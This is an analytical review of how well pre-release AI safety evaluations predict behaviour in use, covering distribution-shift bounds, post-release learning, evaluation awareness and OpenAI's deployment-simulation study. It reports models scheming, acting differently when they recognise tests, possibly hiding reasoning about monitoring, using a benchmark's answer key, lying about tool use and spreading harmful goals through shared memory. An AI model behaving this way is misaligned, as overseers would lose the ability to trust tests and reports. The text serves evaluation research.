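Before release, developers may have only a rough idea of how different the mix will be. A general bound then limits the damage:

|rate in use − rate in test| ≤ √(variance × χ² divergence)

The variance is the variance of individual test results, which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate p. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (weight − 1)² over the test tasks. It is zero if the two mixes are identical, and 0.5625 in the invented example. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, prove the bound for updates that AI agents propose to themselves, but the bound applies to any change in the mix. The bound holds because the difference between the two rates equals the covariance between the weights and the results, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

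At a failure rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099. With a divergence of 1, the bound is √0.0099, or about 10 percentage points, so the failure rate in use could be as high as 11%. A shift can actually reach this limit. Suppose the model always fails in 1% of test situations and never in the others. If those situations make up 11% of real use, the divergence is almost exactly 1 and the failure rate is 11%, which matches the bound.

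For rare harms, the bound is nearly useless because it shrinks only with the square root of the failure rate:

| Failure rate in test | Largest rise at a divergence of 1 | Rise as a multiple of the tested rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 points | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 point | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

A rate of one in a million is guaranteed to at most double only if the divergence is no more than about one in a million, and no realistic test matches real use that closely.

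The divergence is also hard to estimate, because it depends most on requests that are rare in the test and common in real use. A type of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test distribution and 1% of real use adds about 10 to the divergence. A sample of 1,000 test prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such request, so an estimate from it would probably miss the term that matters most. If the test distribution excludes the type, the divergence is infinite. The bound also covers only changes in the mix of requests, and better tools or weaker safeguards can raise the failure rate without changing that mix.

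Knowing something about where failures occur helps much more than knowing the average distance between the mix of situations in testing and the mix in real use. If testers identify the few situations where a model is likely to fail, they can measure those directly and ask how common they will be in real use.

### Measuring a shift before release

Testers can also create a shift on purpose by holding out an entire group and checking how well results from the other groups predict results for it. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues did this in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) for software that locates a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. They first split their recordings at random, then held out all recordings from a given phone, then all recordings from a given person. Finally, they tested the unchanged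 models on recordings made 34 months later with a newer phone.

The random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with holding out a phone and by 0.41 compared with holding out a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a random split, overlapping pieces of the same walk can end up in both training and test data, so the test partly measures memory. The random split of reworded prompts by Angell and colleagues had a similar weakness.

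In a capability evaluation, the groups left out could be families of tasks, red teams, or sets of agent software. If forecasts based on three red teams badly underestimate what a fourth achieves, there is little reason to trust forecasts of what the public will achieve. An accurate forecast for the fourth team is weaker evidence that forecasts for the public are reliable, because four hired teams may resemble each other more than they resemble real attackers.

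### When the system changes during use

All of these methods compare one fixed state with another, but a deployed system can keep changing. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three ways it can learn after release. In-context learning lasts for one session, as the model responds to what has already happened in the conversation. Storage-based learning carries over to later sessions through notes, memories or files. Parameter-based learning changes the model itself. The first two are already widely used, while the third is still mainly a research subject.

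In each case, the response depends on the system's history as well as the request. Two copies that were identical at release can therefore develop differently, and the difference may grow because a system's outputs influence what its users ask next. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that current models already lose some of their safeguards or capabilities over long conversations. A test of single questions can't detect this loss.

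Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) defines its scope differently, excluding memory and document retrieval on the grounds that a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. That is a good reason to worry more about parameter changes. But stored notes also matter when estimating a success rate, since an agent that saves a working attack method may do better next time even if its parameters never change.

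The same article gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. The article proposes limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, with automatic retesting when the system exceeds them, but describes these measures as not yet fully developed. A drift limit would have the same weakness as the divergence bound, because a small average change can hide a large change in rare behaviour. As of January 2026, according to the article, leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

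Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest every copy of a system after every change. They propose running systems through many simulated histories before release to see which behaviours they can develop, then using monitors after release to forecast how each copy's behaviour will change. They acknowledge that such forecasts may face fundamental obstacles, like those in other evolving systems.

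The world can also change in response to the system. Wang and colleagues examined updates to a player of Leduc, a simplified form of poker, that looked like improvements in testing. They found that 2.5% of these updates made the player worse when opponents responded for one step, rising to 51.7% when opponents adapted over eight steps. In a real network, defenders who discover an attack method may block it, so success measured against a fixed target may not last.

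### Bad behaviour that spreads

A propensity test usually examines one copy of a model at a time, but copies in use may share files, memories and websites. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a rare bad tendency could start in one copy and spread to others through these channels. It cites an episode in which xAI's Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. A copy with harmful goals could also spread them deliberately by altering the memory files or standing instructions of other copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also lists spread through shared memory as one of three ways a model's goals could change after release.

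Even limited spread between sessions can make a measured rate far too low. Suppose a bad behaviour arises spontaneously in 1 of 100,000 sessions, and each affected session passes it on to 0.9 others on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 affected sessions per 100,000. A test of isolated sessions would measure only the 1 spontaneous case. If each affected session passed the behaviour on to more than one other on average, the number could keep growing until something stopped it, and no single rate would describe the risk.

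At the time of its analysis, Redwood Research thought serious, deliberate spread was quite unlikely because models were not reliable or stealthy enough, but it expected that to change soon. Of the company safety reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the problem. The report's argument relied largely on the model's limited ability to carry out long plans unnoticed, so it weakens as models improve.

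To measure spread between copies before release, testers would have to run many of them together, with the shared files, memory and permissions they will have in real use. They could then plant a harmless but recognisable habit in one copy and count how many others pick it up. If the habit didn't spread, that would be only weak evidence that harmful goals wouldn't, because a model pursuing such goals might try to pass them on.

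## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the test itself causes the shift, whereas better tools or a new mix of tasks would change the model's success rate even if no one had tested it. Running the test again can't reveal the shift, because each repetition changes the model's behaviour in the same way. A thousand runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, but only in situations that look like the test.

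Researchers call the signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". The term doesn't imply consciousness.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the size of the shift for a given behaviour as

Evaluation Differential = rate in test-like contexts − rate in deployment-like contexts

The tasks are the same in both contexts, and only the instructions, tools, formatting and other cues around them differ. The grader has to score a given output the same way in both contexts, or a change in grading will look like a change in behaviour. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could have a large one for deception and none for coding skill. The definition also doesn't require the model to recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention an AISI study in which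 a model's score for flattering the user differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

They prove that a pooled score can't identify the differential. Suppose an evaluator draws half of the contexts from each kind and reports only the overall rate of some behaviour. Two models could then produce these results:

| | Test-like contexts | Deployment-like contexts | Pooled score | Differential |
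|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | +100 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The models have the same pooled score but different differentials, so the differential can't be calculated from the pooled score. Swapping the first model's two rates gives a differential of −100 points, again with a pooled score of 50%. An ordinary evaluation is less informative than this one because it contains only test-like contexts, so it measures only one of the two rates.

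In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit for real use is 10%. If the differential is −20 points, as other evidence suggests, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, two and a half times the limit. Any differential below −5 points would put the rate in use above the limit, so the developer needs only good evidence of whether the differential is below −5, not a precise estimate.

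They also suggest dividing the differential by the standard deviation of the scores to make different behaviours comparable. This works badly for rare harms. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 test runs and 10 of 100,000 real uses, the normalised differential is about −0.01, which is negligible by the usual conventions even though the behaviour is ten times as common in real use.

To estimate a differential, evaluators rerun the same tasks in contexts that resemble real use, then remove the suspected cues one at a time to see which ones matter. They can also check whether people who don't know which context is which can tell the two sets apart. It is only mildly reassuring if people can't, because a model may pick up on features that people miss. Some tasks have no deployment-like version, so evaluators can't estimate a differential for them.

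### How well do models recognise tests?

The most direct way to find out whether a model can tell that it is being tested is to ask it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI gave a GPT-5.2 detector complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and had it classify each one as a test or a real conversation. In every category of traditional evaluation, the detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It also labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with a school assignment.

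*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found less complete recognition in 12 models that judged 746 transcripts. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

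These figures depend partly on whose transcripts the researchers use. Every judge in a comparison of six models found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the model that wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Detection rates from different transcript collections therefore aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's near-perfect figure may be due as much to the format of its tests as to GPT-5.2.

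In both studies, a model read the finished transcript and then judged whether it came from a test. The answers show that the transcript contained enough cues to tell, but not that the model was using those cues while it worked on the task.

Anthropic tried to measure whether a model recognizes a test while working on it, using the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally). It trained one copy of a model to explain an activation in writing and another to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. In the destructive-coding runs, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate of such signs was under 1% in real conversations from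 users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), explains how the researchers calculated the percentages. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test. The rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, even though a rule this loose could easily produce false alarms. The percentages also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

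They warn against reading the rates as measures of what the model believes. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary, and the explanations sometimes contain false claims. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than the model had openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage. The contrast between 26% and under 1% is good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents tests differently from real conversations, but poor evidence that it recognised 26% of the tests.

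### Recognising a test without saying so

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, typically report how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. These rates are much lower than the detector's. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. The detector had recognised almost all of the same tests.

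Training changes how often a model mentions that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this in o3 during a phase of capabilities-only training. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

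Some developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and these can omit signs that the model knows it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's raw reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries, so outside evaluators working from the summaries would have seen about half of it.

When a model doesn't mention a test, evaluators also learn little about whether it recognized that particular prompt as one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the activations separated test prompts from real ones with a probability above 0.7, on the same scale Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with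 whether the model mentioned a test, and in four of the six models it predicted this no better than a random direction in the activations.

### Does recognition change what the model does?

The clearest causal evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers changed how much the models reasoned about being tested and measured how often the models then took covert actions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing such reasoning raised the rate of covert actions and introducing it lowered the rate.

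The same paper reports that training against scheming made covert actions rarer but also made the models more aware of being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. The experiments don't measure how much the models' behaviour differs between tests and real use, because removing awareness of the test still leaves many other differences between the two settings.

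*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic altered the model's activations to reduce its awareness of being tested, which in some cases made it more likely to misbehave when given an opportunity.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model might do something harmful in a test because it has worked out that a simulated action has no consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives one example in each direction. One model stopped refusing a harmful request when the researchers steered it towards awareness of being tested, and in another case a refusal disappeared when they steered away from that awareness. Developers may not know whether a test overstates or understates harmful behaviour, so they can't correct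 every result by a fixed amount.

In other experiments, greater awareness of being tested did not go with better behaviour. OpenAI reports that during the training phase in which o3's stated awareness rose tenfold, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high in many of the alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

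*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, shows how hard observational data are to interpret. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed awareness of being tested and in 39% of the others. Awareness may have made the model more careful, or the most blatantly dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but it still did what the operator had asked. *SayDo* concludes that awareness did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

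A model can also behave differently when tested without any visible reasoning about the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding convention more often in test-like contexts. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap of 7.0% between test-like and other contexts remained in their main model, and a gap of 65.3% remained in a smaller model. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that such a gap is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

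The same ambiguity has come up in a production model. In a scenario that tests whether a model will falsify logs, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between capabilities training and release, and its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have learned not to write such reasoning down. The company says it is still working on a way to distinguish the two.

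### How much could recognition hide?

A rough bound connects recognition to behaviour. Suppose a model recognises a share s of the test runs, and in the runs it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves as often as it would in real use. Even if it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, the unrecognised runs would still show up in the reading, so

rate in use ≤ reading / (1 − s)

In the hypothetical case, a model that measures 5% in testing can have a rate of 25% in use only if it recognises at least 80% of the test runs. If it recognised 26% of them, the rate in use could be at most 6.8%. If it recognised 98.9%, the formula would give an upper limit above 100%, which does not constrain the rate.

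A trustworthy upper limit on recognition would therefore be very useful, but no existing measure provides one. The detector's rates are too high to give a useful bound, Anthropic's internal rates aren't calibrated, and a model's own remarks give only a lower limit. The bound also fails if the model mainly recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, because the unrecognised runs are then unusually harmless. This is a realistic worry because many tests for deception are elaborate.

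### Which conclusions survive?

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how they are affected if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model did something during a test, the claim that it can do it still holds, whether or not it recognised the test.

When a model passes a test, evaluators still have to check which ability it demonstrated. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, from the style of its questions, then found the answer key and used it. Those successes are evidence of considerable skill, but not of the research ability the benchmark was designed to measure. A claim that a model *cannot* do something is even weaker, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

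If a model can tell that it is being tested, evaluators can say less precisely how often it misbehaves in use. The measured rate is a lower bound on the rate in use if they have good evidence that recognising the test suppresses the behaviour, and an upper bound if they have good evidence that the test makes the behaviour more likely. Without evidence about the direction of the effect, they can't treat the measured rate as either bound.

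The most vulnerable claim is that misconduct will stay below some limit, because a model that misbehaves much less when it can tell it is being tested would also produce a low reading. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to the destructive-coding test in which Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in 16% of runs. They would suspend any claim about real use until someone has measured the behaviour in matched, deployment-like contexts. The internal signs alone don't establish that the model acted differently.

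Heidari and colleagues describe a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside group declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### From safe tests to dangerous settings

There may be a limit to how much more realistic tests can help. A developer who doesn't yet trust a model must test it where it can do little harm, but to be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, and therefore some power to do damage. At least one difference between testing and use therefore remains, however carefully the developer copies everything else. If a model could detect that difference, its good behaviour in safe settings would be weak evidence of how it would behave in dangerous ones. The test could mislead even if the model recognised only some dangerous settings.

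The same problem affects attempts to measure awareness. To validate a detector, researchers need examples of the model's behaviour in real deployment, which don't exist before release. They can build a mock deployment, but it is also a test because it has to be safe.

One reply is that developers only need tests that the current model, with its limited abilities, can't distinguish from real use. To check this, they could ask the model to tell an obvious mock test from a mock deployment, which should be easier than telling a real test from real use. A model that fails the easier task would presumably fail the harder one. But it is difficult to show that the mock task really is easier, because real deployment may contain giveaways that nobody has thought of. The check also works only if the model is trying, since deliberate failure would look the same as inability.

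A more practical approach is to test the model on recorded conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when OpenAI had GPT-5.2 regenerate replies to real conversations, all three of its awareness measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. That is a large improvement on tests that a detector recognises almost every time. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas an unreleased model would be continuing an older model's. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages.

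These were also ChatGPT conversations, where a single reply can usually do only limited harm. For coding agents, which can change files and call other services, OpenAI had a language model simulate the tools' responses. A detector based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. This suggests that a safe imitation of a riskier setting can fool a current model. It doesn't show whether a more capable model would be fooled, or whether the imitation would remain convincing over a long task in which the agent could check the effects of its earlier actions.

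A developer can also raise the stakes gradually, granting a few more permissions at a time and watching what the model does with them. Each step then requires less extrapolation than a full release would. However, the last step is still a move from settings where the developer could contain a failure to settings where it couldn't.

The argument is strongest against relying on behavioural tests alone to rule out deliberate deception by a very capable model. It is much weaker against demonstrations of capability, or against estimates of ordinary mistakes that don't depend on whether anyone is watching. It is also not yet the main obstacle in practice. A model that recognises tests by their exam-style questions and file names doesn't need to reason about whether its surroundings are dangerous, and developers can remove those cues now.

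## How well can behaviour in real use be predicted before release?

In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, a model continues recorded conversations before its release, and evaluators use its replies to forecast how it will behave afterwards. The model seldom recognises that it is being tested, but that doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts with outcomes. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

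The forecasts estimate propensity, meaning how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, for instance by harassing someone or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. None of the 20 rates measures dangerous capability or what a determined attacker could get from the model.

### How a simulated deployment works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
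2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind and count the cases. The rate in the simulation is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Each conversation gets only one new reply, so the simulation can't show how users would respond to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts cover only part of the model's use, because OpenAI left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, its coding product Codex, and use through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. GPT-5 graded the replies both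 before and after release, so comparing the two sets of grades doesn't reveal errors common to both.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcomes. For the earlier releases, the researchers made the forecasts retrospectively.

The researchers compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had behaved badly. OpenAI normally reports how often a new model fails on these. To turn the failure rates into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, to the results of three earlier models in each of nine categories. Forecasts from a line fitted to only three points are fragile, so this second method is a weak baseline.

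Each forecast received a penalty for making the observed count improbable:

penalty = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases among N replies. The researchers averaged the difference in penalties over the categories, then asked how often an average at least this favourable to the simulation would arise if each category's difference were equally likely to favour either method.

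The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes in the rival forecasts. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a poor predictor.

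| Version | p-value against the previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row contains forecasts made entirely before release, and it shows no significant advantage over either method. The final analysis does not support the claim that simulation beats the previous rate. The researchers don't call the 0.047 result confirmatory because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

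### Did misbehaviour become more or less common?

In the study's best-known result, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The cases come from nine kinds of disallowed content over three successive releases. With only 13 cases, the exact 95% intervals are wide, from 64% to nearly 100% for simulation and from 25% to 81% for Challenging Prompts. The intervals should be even wider if several rates tend to rise or fall together in one release.

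In three of its six misses, Challenging Prompts found no extremist replies from any of the models and so predicted no change, which the study counted as wrong. This is fair, since a test that always reads zero can't help detect an increase. But in the 10 cases where both methods predicted a direction, simulation was right 9 times and Challenging Prompts 7, a much smaller gap than when those three misses are included. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9.

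A forum post announcing *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the 92% as a result for GPT-5.4, but the figure pools three releases. GPT-5.4 accounts for 4 of the 13 larger changes. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the two percentages without the counts and doesn't mention that the researchers revised the forecasts after release.

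### How close were the predicted rates?

Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a model release, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

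The individual forecasts ranged from nearly perfect to badly wrong. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
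| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Compared with the rate for GPT-5.2, it implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common. The researchers say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

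The comparison between simulation and the previous rate also depended heavily on a few common misbehaviours, because the penalty gives them the most weight. If fabricated facts had been excluded, simulation would have done better on average. The p-value of 0.66 is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

The researchers argue that accuracy matters most when a rate changes substantially. Simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is problematic because it selects categories by their outcome. A forecast of no change is bound to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 of those categories, and a developer can't know in advance which categories they will be.

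Before release, a developer can select categories only by their forecasts. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. GPT-5.4's real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of the eight, and the forecast was closer to it than GPT-5.2's rate was in four. On this evidence, a predicted change is worth investigating but is not reliable enough to be assumed.

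### Three comparisons that locate the error

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the software and tools that the model has in real use. The researchers separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on the conversations users had with it after release.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Environment |
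| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 simulated on its own | Conversations |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

The third comparison gives the full forecast error. On a logarithmic scale, the first two add up to it exactly:

log(forecast / real rate) = log(forecast / simulated rate on own conversations) + log(simulated rate on own conversations / real rate)

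Suppose using older conversations halves the forecast rate and using a simulated environment multiplies it by 1.5. The forecast is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the real rate. In natural logarithms, the two errors add: −0.693 + 0.405 = −0.288.

The study reports symmetric errors instead, always dividing the larger rate by the smaller. In the example, the two parts become errors of 2 and 1.5 times, while the full error is 1/0.75 = 1.33 times. The parts neither add nor multiply to the full error because the symmetric form doesn't show which errors were too high and which too low. Fixing the environment alone would raise this forecast's error from 1.33 to 2 times.

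The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the change in conversations would have left the forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Chance can't explain the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 3 cases in 200,000 simulated replies, but the real rate would have produced about 70. The researchers suspect that the environment errors arose mainly because the software that generated the replies differed from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

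In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models' remarks about being tested were rarer in the simulation than in real use. This may also be because the simulation lacked tool failures. One commenter on the paper thinks so, and says that broken tools and unexpectedly altered files can prompt such remarks.

A developer can estimate the environment error before release by simulating the *old* model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. If the error is the same for the new model, this corrects the forecast:

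corrected forecast = old real rate × (new simulated rate / old simulated rate)

For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0 per 100,000 and its simulated rate was 37.6. Scaling GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by the same ratio gives a corrected forecast of 54.4, much closer to its real rate of 63.4. But across the nine categories for which the study lists all the necessary rates, the correction would have cut the typical error only from a factor of about 1.48 to 1.39, improving four forecasts and worsening four. The environment error evidently varied between categories, so it isn't purely a calibration error.

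Changing conversations could also have more than a 2.5-fold effect in other cases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product, and users might make very different requests of a model with powerful new tools. The researchers warn that their results don't show that the method would work after such a change. The split also follows only one of two possible orders. The other would require GPT-5.4's real replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, which don't exist.

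Conversations can change even without a new model. In the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between consecutive releases. The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over several weeks and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

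### How rare a new misbehaviour could the audit find?

The 20 forecasts cover only kinds of misbehaviour that have already been described. For new kinds, the researchers calculated the lowest rate of occurrence at which they could expect their audit to detect one. They assumed that the audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each kind must have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

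For a sample of 700,000 conversations, the limit is about 2.9 per 100,000, the rate at which the sample would contain 20 cases on average. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but a behaviour just below the limit could still occur almost 29 times in every million replies.

Those 700,000 conversations took place after GPT-5.4's release. The study had only about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to base a simulation on. By the same calculation, the limit for an audit of that size is about 10 per 100,000 rather than 2.9, so the pre-release check is considerably less sensitive.

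Little direct evidence supports the assumption of a perfect audit. The researchers found that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking before release, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was relatively common in that model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI removed a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed most cases of a new and serious misbehaviour.

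A few cases of a known misbehaviour are enough to estimate its rate roughly. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no case. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that won't help if the failure depends on a tool that the old conversations never involved.

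### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and services that have since changed. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated tool call could get the same response
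- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which harmless commands could actually run
- a database of tool calls and responses from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

With all four aids, the GPT-5.4 detector mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is near chance, compared with 11.6% with no aids. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits added up.

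GPT-5.4 both produced the imitation and judged it, so it may have missed flaws that another judge would notice. Realistic responses also don't guarantee accurate forecasts. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 itself continued the recorded tasks, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. But the most useful aid in that case may have been the record of GPT-5.4's original actions. The researchers acknowledge that the record helps less when the new model acts very differently from the original, and a new kind of misbehaviour is most likely to appear in those tasks.

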